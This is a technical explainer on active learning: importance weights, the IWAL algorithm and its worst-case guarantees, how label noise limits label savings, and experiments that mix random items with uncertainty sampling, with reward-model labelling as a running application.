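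A simple model often cannot match the best predictions in every region. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A more flexible model can fit the curve in every region, so it avoids this trade-off.

For a flexible model, the random share gives some protection even without weights. Since no region's share of the labelled set is less than λ times its share of the pool, the same is true of the set of items that the model gets wrong. Therefore:

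error on the pool ≤ error on the labelled set / λ

If a model gets 0.5% of the labelled distribution wrong and λ is 0.1, its error on the pool is at most 5%. For model f, the limit is 185%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The inequality is useful only when a model does well on the labelled items.

When labels are noisy, no model can reach a low error. If people agree on a comparison only 75% of the time, even the best prediction is wrong on a quarter of the labels. The inequality still holds for excess error, which is the model's error minus the error of the best possible prediction for each item. A model with 0.5% excess error on the labelled distribution has at most 5% on the pool.

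The labelled-set error in this inequality is the error on new items chosen in the same way, not the error on the training labels. A large network can memorise 2,000 labels and make no training errors, so its training error doesn't bound its error on the pool. In the example, it would have only 190 labels to learn from for 95% of the items. A flexible model doesn't have to accept more errors in one region to reduce them in another, but its flexibility doesn't make up for the missing labels.

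### Correcting the bias when items leave the pool

Real labelling projects rarely label an item twice. Each chosen item leaves the pool, so its chance on later draws is zero, and ordinary importance weights then give an estimate that is too low. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that correct for this. If q is the chance of choosing the item on the m-th of n draws, its weight is:

v = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

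All the weights are 1 if every remaining item is equally likely on each draw, or if people label the whole pool. Suppose people label 2,000 of 100,000 items, and a coin flip on each draw picks a random item 10% of the time. Any item other than the top-ranked one then gets a weight of 9.82 if chosen on the first draw and 10 if chosen on the last. The top-ranked item gets 0.02 on the first draw and almost zero on the last. These weights are nearly the same as the scaled weights for the fixed quota.

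The team first tested the weights by fitting a straight line to 101 points that did not follow a linear trend. The selection rule favoured points far from those already labelled, so it over-represented unusual ones. Across 1,000 runs, weighted training gave a line with lower error than unweighted training and needed few labels to come close to the best possible line. The pattern was the same when the team used a coin flip with λ = 0.1.

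They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To imitate the difficulties of real data, they gave 10% of the images random labels and made zeros 100 times as common as nines. Each run started with 10 random images and added one image at a time, favouring images on which plausible versions of the network disagreed. Weighting the labelled images removed the bias from the estimated loss, with similar or lower variance, but networks trained with this weighting did slightly worse on the test images. With clothing images, balanced digits and a different way of measuring uncertainty, weighted training gave similar or slightly worse results.

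The researchers explain this by comparing two biases. A trained network looks better on its training labels than on new data, because it has overfitted them. Active learning picks harder items than usual, which makes the network look worse. In the digit experiment the two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled, so removing the sampling bias left the overfitting bias uncorrected. For the straight line, overfitting was small and the sampling bias was large, so removing the sampling bias helped.

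These networks were tiny by current standards. The team argues that this strengthens the result, because weights should help even less with a more complex model. The digit task also had few labels, and overfitting usually shrinks as labels accumulate, so a large labelling project might benefit more from weights. Farquhar and colleagues advise using weights when overfitting is likely to be small or the data are very unbalanced. They also recommend weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting the evaluation labels is not a concern.

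Most researchers who use active learning with neural networks ignore the question. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that cite an influential 2017 study of active learning for images. Two mentioned the bias, and none corrected it.

### Why weights fade in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton found that long training can also remove the effect of weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared for most of the weights.

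They also checked whether the networks agreed about individual images. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote of nine networks that differed only in their random starting points. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different starting points. Majority votes vary less than single networks' predictions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point.

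The explanation is that the usual training loss never quite reaches zero, so once a network classifies every training item correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its scores larger. For an item classified correctly by a wide margin, the loss is roughly e^(−s), where s is the score in favour of the right label. Multiplying this loss by a weight w has the same effect as lowering the score by ln w, which is 5.5 points for a weight of 256 and 2.3 for a weight of 10. As scores grow, this shift matters less and less, and the boundary settles where it leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its position then depends on where the training items lie rather than on their weights.

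Earlier researchers had proved this for networks without the usual nonlinear steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to explain Byrd and Lipton's results. Weights can still matter in practice, because training stops after a limited number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the effect of the weights then depends partly on how well they balance the training data against the target data.

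Whether weights matter can therefore depend on how long the model is trained. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train it for this kind of task for three or four passes over the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A reward model trained for only a few passes could thus respond strongly to weights.

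The weights' effect also depends on other training choices. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect by limiting how far the scores could grow. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. Developers often use the two methods for the same purpose, so a small change in training could alter what the weights do.

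Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, each with thousands of examples. In active learning, the large weights would fall on a few hundred scattered items, so their results may not carry over exactly. But one of their findings supports adding random items even when weighting has little effect. Removing images of one class from the training set changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the remaining images to compensate did not reverse this. For a large network trained for a long time, having labels from a region of the data seems to matter more than how heavily those labels are weighted.

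A developer could rebalance the labelled set by leaving out some of the uncertain items. In the two-model example, matching the pool's proportions exactly would mean keeping only 10 of the 1,810 labels from the uncertain region, which would discard 90% of all the labels. For a large network, training on all the labels without weights is usually more sensible. The developer should still record every query probability, because nobody can reconstruct the weights later without them.

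## What does importance-weighted active learning guarantee in the worst case?

Importance weights make an error estimate correct on average, but the estimates from a developer's single labelled set may still be far off. A guarantee about the finished model therefore has to limit the estimation error in a single run, for every model that training might choose. Importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), designed by Beygelzimer and colleagues, has such a guarantee. It holds however noisy the labels are, and even if no candidate model fits the data well.

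Under this guarantee, IWAL eventually finds the best available model and needs at most a constant multiple of the labels that learning from random items would take. That multiple can be large, so IWAL may do worse than random sampling with the same number of labels.

### The algorithm

IWAL works through the items one at a time, in random order:

1. The program looks at the next item.
2. It computes the item's query probability, p, from the item itself and everything it has learned so far.
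3. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability p.
4. On heads, a person labels the item, and the program stores it with an importance weight of 1/p. On tails, the program skips the item for good.
5. The program retrains, choosing the candidate model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored items.

To estimate a model's average loss, the program divides its weighted total by T, the number of items considered so far, including the skipped ones. The method does not specify how to compute p. The rule may use every earlier label, but not the current item's label, which is still unknown.

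### The guarantee with a floor

The simplest guarantee, Theorem 1 in the paper, requires a floor, p_min, that no query probability falls below. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model h then satisfies

|L_T(h) − L(h)| ≤ (√2 / p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

Here L(h) is the model's true average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L_T(h) is the weighted estimate after T items. |H| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and 100,000 items, every estimate is within 1.5 percentage points of the true loss if p_min is 1, and within 15 points if p_min is 0.1.

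This limit shrinks to zero as T grows, so the model with the lowest weighted loss gets as close as desired to the best candidate. In the four-group example, suppose the learner queries every point in the centre group and one in ten elsewhere. After 10,000 points, the inner-left group has about 50 labels, each with a weight of 10, for a total of about 500. The worse threshold misclassifies this group, while the better one misclassifies the left half of the centre group, which has a total weight of only about 250. Weighted training therefore chooses the better threshold.

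For a single candidate model h, the weights ensure that each item adds L(h) to the weighted total on average, whatever happened earlier. The running total of the differences from L(h) is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. No single item can change it by more than 1/p_min. By Azuma's inequality, the chance that it is more than z√T/p_min from zero after T items is below 2e^(−z²/2).

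Dividing the total by T gives the error of the estimate. With |H| candidates, the chance that at least one estimate goes wrong is at most |H| times the chance that a single estimate does. Choosing z to bring this chance down to δ gives the formula.

Beygelzimer and colleagues compare this limit with the standard one for ordinary learning and conclude that IWAL needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels, which is 200 times as many when p_min = 0.1.

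### Why the real cost is lower

The figure of 200 is far too pessimistic. If IWAL queries every item with probability exactly 0.1, it is plain random sampling, so it needs the same number of labels as ordinary learning.

Labelling each of T items with probability p_min gives about p_min·T random labels. The error of an estimate from m random labels shrinks like 1/√m, so with these labels it shrinks like 1/√(p_min·T). Theorem 1 only shows that the error shrinks like 1/(p_min·√T). With p_min = 0.1 and T = 100,000, these rates are 0.01 and 0.032, respectively.

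The difference arises because Azuma's inequality assumes every step could be as large as 1/p_min. An item with a query probability of 0.1 adds ten times its loss when it is queried, but that happens only one time in ten. Its average squared contribution is at most 1/p_min, while the proof based on Azuma's inequality allows for 1/p_min². In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) use the smaller figure to prove a bound whose main term does shrink like 1/√(p_min·T). In the worst case, IWAL's estimates are therefore roughly as precise as those from p_min·T random labels.

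### How a floor differs from a random share

A floor of 0.1 is much more expensive than a random share of 0.1. The floor applies to every item, so in a pool of 100,000 it requires about 10,000 labels. The random share applies to the budget. With n = 2,000 and λ = 0.1, it pays for 200 random labels, which give each item a 0.2% chance of selection. In general, a random share creates a floor of about

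p_min = λn/N

If the pool grows to a million items and the budget stays at 2,000, λ is still 0.1 but the floor falls to 0.02%. A particular group of 100 items would then get 0.02 random labels on average, down from 0.2. With a fixed floor of 0.1, the group would average ten labels in either pool, but the number of labels needed to maintain the floor would rise from 10,000 to 100,000. A developer also can't fix the budget exactly in advance with IWAL, because the coin flips determine how many labels it requests.

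For p_min = 0.002, the factor 2/p_min² is 500,000, which is too large to be useful. The sharper limit gives p_min·N = λn, or 200 random labels, which matches the minimum effective sample size of a weighted estimate. In the worst case, weighted training with a random share of λ = 0.1 therefore needs roughly ten times as many labels as random sampling, ignoring constant factors.

### A rule that needs no floor

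Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule, called loss-weighting, for computing query probabilities without a floor. The program keeps a list of candidate models and removes any whose weighted loss on the labeled items exceeds the lowest by more than a margin Δ. An item's query probability is the largest difference in loss on that item between any two listed models, over all its possible labels. If the loss counts mistakes, this probability is 1 when at least two listed models disagree about the item and 0 when they all agree.

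Loss-weighting therefore judges confidence by every model that still fits the labels, which is the remedy suggested for the four-group example.

Theorem 2 gives what the paper calls a fallback guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best candidate never leaves the list, and the final model's true loss is within 2Δ of the best. After t items, the margin is

Δ = √((8/t) × ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

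Apart from the logarithm, this margin shrinks like 1/√t, as it would for a learner that sees every label. IWAL requests at most one label per item, so it cannot need many times more labels than ordinary learning. But the margin is wide in practice. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, 2Δ is 34 percentage points after 10,000 items and nearly 4 points after a million.

The rule does not need a floor on p because the proof compares pairs of listed models. The weight 1/p multiplies the difference between two models' losses on an item, and p is at least as large as that difference. The product therefore never exceeds 1, however small p is.

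### How many labels it requests

The saving depends on how quickly the listed models come to agree, which is measured by the disagreement coefficient, θ. For a loss that counts mistakes, θ is defined using the models that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the items. It is the smallest number such that, for every r, the items on which at least one of these models differs from the best one make up at most a fraction θr of all items.

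For example, suppose the model is a threshold on a line of evenly spread points. Thresholds that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the points can lie on either side of it, so together they differ from it on at most 2r of the points, and θ = 2. If instead 1,000 candidate models each differ from the best model on a separate 0.1% of the items, together they differ from it on every item, so θ = 1,000.

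Theorem 7 states that the expected number of labels requested from T items is at most

4θK × (L*T + a term that grows like √T, up to logarithms)

L* is the best candidate's average loss, and K depends on the loss function and is 1 for a loss that counts mistakes. In the threshold example, the main term is 8% of the items if the best candidate is wrong on 1% of them, and 80% if it is wrong on 10%. Above 12.5%, the theorem does not guarantee any saving.

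The best model's loss matters because two models that are each wrong on 10% of the items can disagree on up to 20% of them. If they are equally good, labels cannot rule out either one, so the learner keeps querying the items they disagree about.

This makes the theorem uninformative for many reward models, since L* is at least 25% when people agree on only 75% of comparisons. Reward models also usually use logistic loss. If the difference between two scores ranges from −B to B, the paper's limit on K for this loss is 1 + e^B. This limit is about 100 when B is 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence.

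### How label noise limits every active learner

No active learning algorithm can completely avoid the effect of noise. Theorem 9 shows that for any set of candidate models, there is some data distribution on which every active learner needs at least on the order of dη²/ε² labels. Here η is the best candidate's error rate, up to 25%, and the learner must get within ε of it at least half the time. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the candidates can label in every possible way.

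The proof uses one very common item with an obvious label and d − 1 rare items with noisy labels. With η = 10% and ε = 1%, each rare item gets its more likely label about 58% of the time. The learner needs on the order of 144 labels to find out which label is more likely for a rare item, and it must do this for most of them. Skipping the common item doesn't make the rare items' labels any less noisy.

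Random sampling needs on the order of dη/ε² labels on the same data, because it wastes most of them on the common item. Ignoring constants, active learning therefore needs about η times as many labels as random sampling in this example, which is a tenth as many when η is 10% and a quarter as many when it is 25%.

A developer who can accept a rough model can need far fewer labels. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method, A², for which the number of labels needed to place a threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, provided ε is more than 16 times η. If the best threshold has an error of 1%, the developer gets these savings only by accepting a guaranteed error limit no lower than 17%.

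Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that for every set of candidate models, the leading term in the optimal number of labels is smaller for active learning than for random sampling, by a factor proportional to η. This term does not include the disagreement coefficient. But it dominates only when ε is very small, so the result may not describe a project with a few thousand labels.

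### What the experiments showed

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested loss-weighting on handwritten 3s and 5s, using 1,000 training images of each. They reduced each image to 25 numbers and trained a linear classifier. With IWAL, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on all 2,000 labels but used fewer than a third of them.

They also tested a version with a floor of 0.1 that works with other kinds of model. People label the first tenth of the data, and the program trains ten decision trees on random resamples of it. For each later item, the query probability is 1 if the trees disagree and 0.1 if they all agree. The program then uses the weights to decide which labelled items to keep, and trains a final tree on those. On the 3s and 5s, this version matched ordinary learning while using 66% of the labels. The table shows the results on five other data sets, where ordinary learning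 used every label.

| Data set | IWAL error | Ordinary learning error | Share of labels IWAL used |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% |
| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 68% |
| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44% |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82% |

The differences in error are small. The largest, on pima, is seven of the 230 test items. On letter, IWAL did worse by about 48 of 6,000 items, which could be chance. A bigger limitation is that the table does not compare IWAL with training on the same number of randomly chosen items. A tree trained on a random 75% of the letter data might have done just as well.

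These results also don't support a random share of a tenth. Together, the fully labelled first tenth and the floor sent about 19% of the items to labellers regardless of uncertainty, which made up nearly half of all the labels on the adult dataset and about a quarter on the letter dataset.

### Later algorithms

The list of models that loss-weighting keeps is impractical for most kinds of model. It is also fragile, because if an approximation removes the best model by mistake, that model never returns. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues therefore replaced the list with two models for each item: the one with the lowest weighted error so far, and the one with the lowest weighted error among models that give the item the opposite label. If their errors are close, the item's label is in doubt, so the program requests it. As the gap widens, the probability of a request falls, but it never reaches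 zero. With the settings from the team's experiments, after 10,000 items, the program always requests the label if the gap is under 9 percentage points, and does so about 13% of the time if the gap is 30 points.

The proof for this method addresses confident errors by showing that, with high probability, every past item on which the learner's current model differs from the best candidate model had at least a 50% chance of selection. This guarantee does not cover errors that the best candidate also makes.

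The team tested the method with decision trees and compared it with random sampling at equal numbers of labels. It was barely better at telling 3s from 5s, moderately better at classifying all ten digits, and much better on KDDCUP99, a data set with far less noise. This fits the theory, in which the method reduces the number of labels needed by less as the best model's error grows.

Huang, Langford, Schapire and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, went further with a method called Active Cover. It makes query probabilities as low as it can without letting the weighted comparisons between models become too variable. In the practical version, the floor after t items is

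p_min = 1/(√(te) + ln t), or 1/2 if that is smaller

where e is the estimated error. If e is 10%, the floor is about 2.5% after 10,000 items and 0.3% after a million. The floor applies only to items on which good candidates disagree. On the rest, the query probability is zero and the program trains on its own predictions. This cannot make the program discard the best candidate, because the good candidates all make the same prediction there. But if they are all wrong, no label will reveal it. The uniform draws in a random share do not have this gap.

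Huang and colleagues compared Active Cover, IWAL and some variants on 22 data sets, with budgets from 10 to 10,240 labels. They scored each method by how much it reduced error, averaged over the budgets, relative to ordinary learning with default settings. When they picked the best settings for each data set, the active methods scored between 15% and 16%, and ordinary learning scored 9.5%. When each method kept the same settings for all 22 data sets, Active Cover and ordinary learning both scored 7.2%, and the other active methods scored up to 9.5%. The second comparison is more realistic, because a developer with few labels has little data for tuning.

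### Reusing the labels for another model

A developer might use today's reward model to choose which items to label, then train a larger model on those labels. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues present IWAL as suitable for such reuse because its weighted error estimates are unbiased for any model, including types not used in the selection. van Tulder (2012) examined this claim in a master's thesis, *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, and rejected it. The weights make the estimates correct on average, but they add no information about areas where selection with the first model produced few labels.

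van Tulder and Loog illustrate this with four clusters on a line, labelled plus, minus, plus and minus. The outer two hold 1% of the items each. A linear model cannot classify all four correctly, so it concentrates its queries between the two large clusters. A more flexible model could learn the small clusters too, but the selected set contains few labels from them. In small samples, the flexible model did better with random labels.

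Heavy weights can also make IWAL less accurate than random sampling. In another artificial data set, two dense clusters sat inside a sparse ring of points with the opposite labels. The researchers used a linear model to choose which items to label, then trained a second model, with curved boundaries, on those items. When there were 500 items to choose from, the second model's error was 4.2% with IWAL's labels and 2.8% with random ones. With 10,000 items, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted point from the ring distorted the model. The researchers had difficulty producing this effect on purpose, so it may be uncommon.

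Their results on four existing data sets were mixed. On Arabic handwriting data, a polynomial classifier did better with items chosen by IWAL than with randomly chosen ones, while uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling. On a mushroom data set, IWAL was close to random sampling and uncertainty sampling was again much worse. But IWAL did worse than the other methods in some cases, and removing its weights often helped, though on the handwriting data this made the labels less reusable.

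The researchers could guarantee reuse only when the two models were almost the same. The first must be able to represent everything the second can, and the second must be able to represent the best solution the first would find. A larger reward model usually fails the first condition.

### Common methods without the guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns the weighted loss, so its guarantee does not cover the usual practice of adding a fixed quota of random items to the most uncertain ones and training without weights. In the four-group example with λ = 0.1, a learner trained without weights keeps the worse threshold even as the number of labels grows without limit.

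A developer could bring the method within the theorem by flipping a separate coin for each item to decide whether to label it. The query probability could be 1 above some level of uncertainty and p_min below it, as long as training uses the weights. The theorem would still assume that all the items come from one fixed distribution, so it would not cover a chatbot's new responses after further training.

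The result that IWAL approaches the best candidate assumes that training finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, and no known method can ensure this for large neural networks. Theorem 1's limit on estimation error covers whichever model training finds, but it grows with the number of candidates. A small network with 80,000 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2^2,560,000 candidate models. Bringing the limit below 10 percentage points for this network would take about 355 million labels, even if people labelled every item.

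The 2010 rule does not transfer easily to large networks either. Such a network can often change its prediction for one item with almost no effect on its predictions for other items. The gap between the two models would then be close to zero, and the program would request nearly every label.

Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, give a guarantee that does not depend on the number of candidates or on finding the best one. It limits the average gap between a model's weighted training loss and its loss on new items. The proof imagines two possible items at each step, only one of which the learner sees. The limit depends on I, the amount of information that the final model's loss on one of them gives about which item the learner saw:

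average gap ≤ (2/p_min) × average of √(2I)

This guarantee applies to neural networks if the loss is bounded and the query probabilities have a floor. But it holds only on average over many runs, and it does not show that the training loss will be low. With p_min = 0.1, keeping the gap below 10 percentage points also requires I to be at most about 0.00002 bits, if it is the same at every step. I can be far larger for a network that memorises its labels.

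## What happened in experiments that varied the mix?

Lu, Li and Lin (2023) report in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning* that selecting a small share of items at random can make uncertainty sampling work where it would otherwise fail, and does little harm where it already works. They made 10% of the selection random and got competitive results on many benchmark data sets. They attribute this to the random items offsetting the bias of uncertainty sampling while adding only a little variance.

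Another paper by the same team, *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (2023), suggests why adding random samples lowers accuracy so little. It compares 17 selection rules with random sampling on two-class data. Uncertainty sampling was the best rule on most data sets, but its lead over random sampling was usually less than three percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the whole labelling process. If choosing 10% of the items at random reduced that lead by a tenth, the loss would usually be less than 0.3 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

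Four other studies tested mixtures, with conflicting results. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) covers a slightly different problem, in which a developer already has every label and wants to train on only some of the items. The table shows what each study did. "Positives" are items of the class the learner is trying to find.

| Study | Data | Model | Random shares tried | Runs |
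|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazerouni and colleagues | Artificial clusters with 0.5% positives; handwritten digits with 1.5% positives | Small neural network | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 100 |
| *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* | 15 data sets with 100 or more features | Logistic regression | Several | 10 |
| Ayed and Hayou, first test | Artificial data with 20 features | Logistic regression | 0, 0.1 and 1 | 10 |
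| Ayed and Hayou, second test | Small photographs in 10 or 100 classes | ResNet image classifiers | Several | 3 |
| Bouneffouf | French call-centre utterances | Rule-based classifier | Fixed shares such as 0.5, and shares adjusted during labelling | Not stated |

### Rare items in scattered clusters

Mixtures did best in the experiments by Kazerouni and colleagues, where the positives were rare and scattered. Their artificial pool had 100,000 points in 300 clusters. Ten clusters were positive, and the team thinned them until they held only 0.5% of the points. The network started with no labels and received 100 in each round.

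The main measure was recall at 90% precision, the fraction of all positives that the network finds when 90% of its positive predictions must be correct. After 6,000 labels, balanced mixtures scored much higher than pure uncertainty sampling or pure random sampling, but even the best mixtures reached only about 12% recall.

Random shares of 20% and 80% gave similar results on a measure that combines precision at every level of recall, but the 20% share had higher recall at 90% precision. If the ten positive clusters are the same size, each holds 0.05% of the pool. The 1,200 random labels in a 20% share would then reach four or five clusters on average, and the 4,800 in an 80% share would reach nine. The 20% share probably found fewer clusters through random sampling, but it left four times as many labels for uncertain items. Those extra labels seem to have improved recall at 90% precision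 more than extra random labels did.

The team repeated the test on handwritten digits, with 0, 1 and 4 as the positives. Choosing 20% of the items to label at random clearly beat pure uncertainty sampling at around 3,000 labels, but the advantage became marginal with more labels. One would expect this if the random items mainly help find positives sooner that uncertainty sampling would eventually find.

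The team also tried exploring with a rule that favours points far from any labelled one, and this worked better than uniform sampling. On the artificial data, a mixture that used this rule for half of its labels did as well with fewer than 2,000 labels as pure uncertainty sampling did with 14,000. In further tests with the same rule, the mixture's advantage shrank as positives became more common and disappeared when they made up half of the pool.

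The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the mixtures. Pure uncertainty sampling had no random seed set, and an ordinary seed set might have provided some of the benefit of the random share. The researchers also chose which shares to highlight after trying all of them and scoring the results on 10,000 further labelled points. They acknowledge that this approach may not suit a real project, where a developer rarely has that many spare labels.

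### When the uncertain labels are poor

In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang found that mixing did not solve the problem. They studied projects with fewer labels than features (the measurements that describe each item), using data sets from fields such as finance, ecology and chemistry. To give uncertainty sampling a good chance, they balanced the classes and removed every training item that a linear model could not classify correctly.

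Each run started with six random labels and continued until the number of labels reached a quarter of the number of features, or 3,000 for the largest data set. Random sampling usually beat uncertainty sampling over a wide range of budgets. When uncertainty sampling won at those budgets, its margin tended to be small. On nine of the 15 data sets, uncertainty sampling's median best-case gain was smaller than its median worst-case loss.

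The researchers then tried coin-flip mixtures with different random shares. Every mixture still did worse than random sampling at a large fraction of the budgets. Raising the random share gradually moved the results from those of pure uncertainty sampling towards those of pure random sampling.

Confident errors can't explain this failure, because the team proved that it also occurs when the learner measures uncertainty from the true boundary between the classes. That measure identifies exactly which items are hard, so the learner can't miss a region by wrongly treating its items as easy. In the experiments, it did even worse than the ordinary learner.

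Hard items give little information about which features matter. Suppose one feature determines the label and the others are noise. An item's distance from the true boundary is then the absolute value of that one feature. This value is close to zero for the most uncertain items, so the useful feature barely separates the two classes among the labelled items. When there are more features than labelled items, the noise features can separate the classes by chance, and the classifier relies on them instead.

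Logistic regression, when it can separate the labelled items perfectly, settles on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. With d features and n labels, the noise alone can produce a gap of about √(d/n), measured from the boundary to the nearest items. The useful feature alone produces a gap equal to the items' distance from the true boundary. The widest combined gap comes from weighting each source in proportion to the gap it can produce, so

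weight on noise ÷ weight on the useful feature ≈ √(d/n) ÷ average distance of the labelled items from the true boundary

The bounds in the paper's theorem have this form. For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 100 labels, so √(d/n) is about 3.2, and each noise feature has a standard deviation of 1. If random items lie 2 units from the boundary on average, the ratio for random sampling is 3.2/2, or 1.6. If uncertain items lie 0.1 units away, the ratio for uncertainty sampling is 3.2/0.1, or 32. For a new item 2 units from the boundary, the classifier trained on random items is wrong about 10% of the time, while the one trained on uncertain items is wrong about 47% of the time, little better than guessing.

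With a random share of λ = 0.1, the average distance rises only from 0.1 to 0.29. The error on the new item falls from 47% to 43%.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The team removed the quarter or half of the items closest to the true boundary, so that the learner could not choose them. Uncertainty sampling then beat random sampling at many budgets, even on the data set where it had previously done worst. Developers can't do the same, because nobody knows the true boundary during labelling. Excluding the items closest to the current model's boundary did not help, since many of the hard items remained. L2 regularisation and a similar penalty, L1, closed the gap only when strong enough to make both methods inaccurate.

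On most of the data sets, though, uncertainty sampling overtook random sampling once the budget was large enough. It also did better over a broad range of budgets when the researchers kept the original class proportions, in which one class was often much rarer than the other. This is probably because random sampling then uses most of its labels on the common class, as it did in Lewis and Catlett's news experiment.

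### Removing harm and diluting it

These results conflict because uncertainty sampling can go wrong in different ways. If it ignores some regions of the data, the labels it does collect may still be useful, and a small random share can supply the few that are missing and remove most of the harm. But if the labels it collects are themselves poor, each random item helps only by replacing one of them, so results improve gradually as the random share grows.

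The table compares the two cases. For the ignored regions, it assumes a budget of 2,000 labels and ten regions, each holding 1% of the pool. The model gets each region wrong until one random label there corrects it. The last column continues the example with 1,000 features and 100 labels.

| Random share (λ) | Average error on the pool from ignored regions | Error on an item 2 units from the boundary, with poor uncertain labels |
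|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 38% |
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | 25% |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 10% |

Choosing 10% of the labeled items at random removes 87% of the harm from ignored regions, so a much larger random share would waste labels that uncertainty sampling could use better. The same 10% removes only a little over a tenth of the harm from poor labels, and in that case the best choice is to stop using uncertainty sampling until there are more labels.

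The errors in the first column are optimistic because they assume one random label is enough for each region, and a region may need five or ten. In that case, the error would fall more slowly as λ rises, but still much faster than in the second case, as long as the random share supplied enough labels to each region.

The recoveries that Lu and colleagues report fit the first case better, because a 10% share of random samples could hardly help a learner recover if most of the labels it chose by uncertainty were poor. The artificial data used by Kazerouni and colleagues also fit the first case, since the positives lay in separate clusters that a learner could easily miss.

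Uncertainty sampling can select items from regions that have no labels yet. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a paper on classifiers under attack, describes it as a very good way to discover unknown classes. This works if the model's predictions are uncertain for items unlike those it was trained on. Random samples then add less, because uncertainty sampling will send some of the new items to labellers anyway. They matter most when the model assigns new items to an existing class with high confidence.

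### Random items with importance weights

Ayed and Hayou scored every item in a data set, kept the highest-ranked ones, and added items drawn at random from the rest. In training, they gave the random items larger importance weights. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of adding random items from the effect of the weights.

The first test used a million artificial items and scored each by how strongly it would change the model. For logistic regression, this score depends on the difference between an item's label and its predicted probability, so items with surprising labels tend to score higher. For example, if 90% of items of some kind are plus, the 10% that are minus tend to score higher. When the researchers kept only 20% of the data, every item chosen by score had the less likely label for its kind. A model trained on those items alone learns the pattern backwards, even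 with more data.

With a random share of 10% and weights, the model's error approached the lowest possible level as the amount of data grew, whatever fraction of the data the researchers kept. At the larger fractions, the mixture needed a third to a half as many items as random selection to reach the same error. But when the researchers kept just 10% of the data, random selection did better.

The weights help explain why. When a developer keeps a tenth of the data and picks a tenth of that at random, each random item must count 91 times as much as an item chosen by score. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is only 12% of the items kept, barely more than the random items alone would provide. If the developer keeps half of the data instead, the weight falls to 11 and the effective sample size rises to 31%. The score's usefulness also matters, and in this case the score chose only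 surprising labels at the smallest fractions.

Uncertainty sampling can't favour items with unlikely labels, because it selects items before anyone has labelled them. The second test is closer to active learning, because one of its three scores was the entropy of the model's predictions, which does not depend on the labels.

In that test, the researchers trained ResNet classifiers on small photographs. When they kept less than about 30% of the data, selecting by any of the three scores generally did worse than selecting at random. Adding weighted random items consistently improved the results at these fractions. With the best random share for each fraction, the mixtures also beat random selection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The best share varied, and the researchers warn that it can be hard to find. Choosing the share after seeing the results also favours the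 mixtures, particularly with only three runs.

Selecting a small fraction of the data by score leaves out most of it and may also pick unusually unhelpful items. Both problems may have done harm here. Ayed and Hayou suggest using more of the budget for random items when the fraction kept is 10% or less. This would help with either problem and also reduce the very large weights.

### Adjusting the share during labelling

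A fixed share of random samples did badly in Bouneffouf's experiment, which used a pool of 3.9 million call-centre utterances and a budget of 2,000 labels. The experiment tested uncertainty sampling, committee disagreement and a rule that favours items in dense parts of the pool. Each method ran alone, with a fixed random share, and with a random share that changed during labelling.

The best results came from a method called EG-Active. It starts with a list of possible values for the random share, all equally likely, and draws one each round. It then measures how much the classifier's predictions change after the new label. Values that produce large changes become more likely in later rounds. Bouneffouf reports that EG-Active found a good share faster than the earlier method by Osugi and colleagues.

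This is weak evidence against fixed shares. The only fixed share the paper names is 0.5, and a poor result at 0.5 does not mean 0.1 would fail. The paper also does not define "regret", its performance measure. The labels came from a rule-based classifier trained on 7,765 human-labelled utterances, so a learner could score well by copying that classifier's mistakes.

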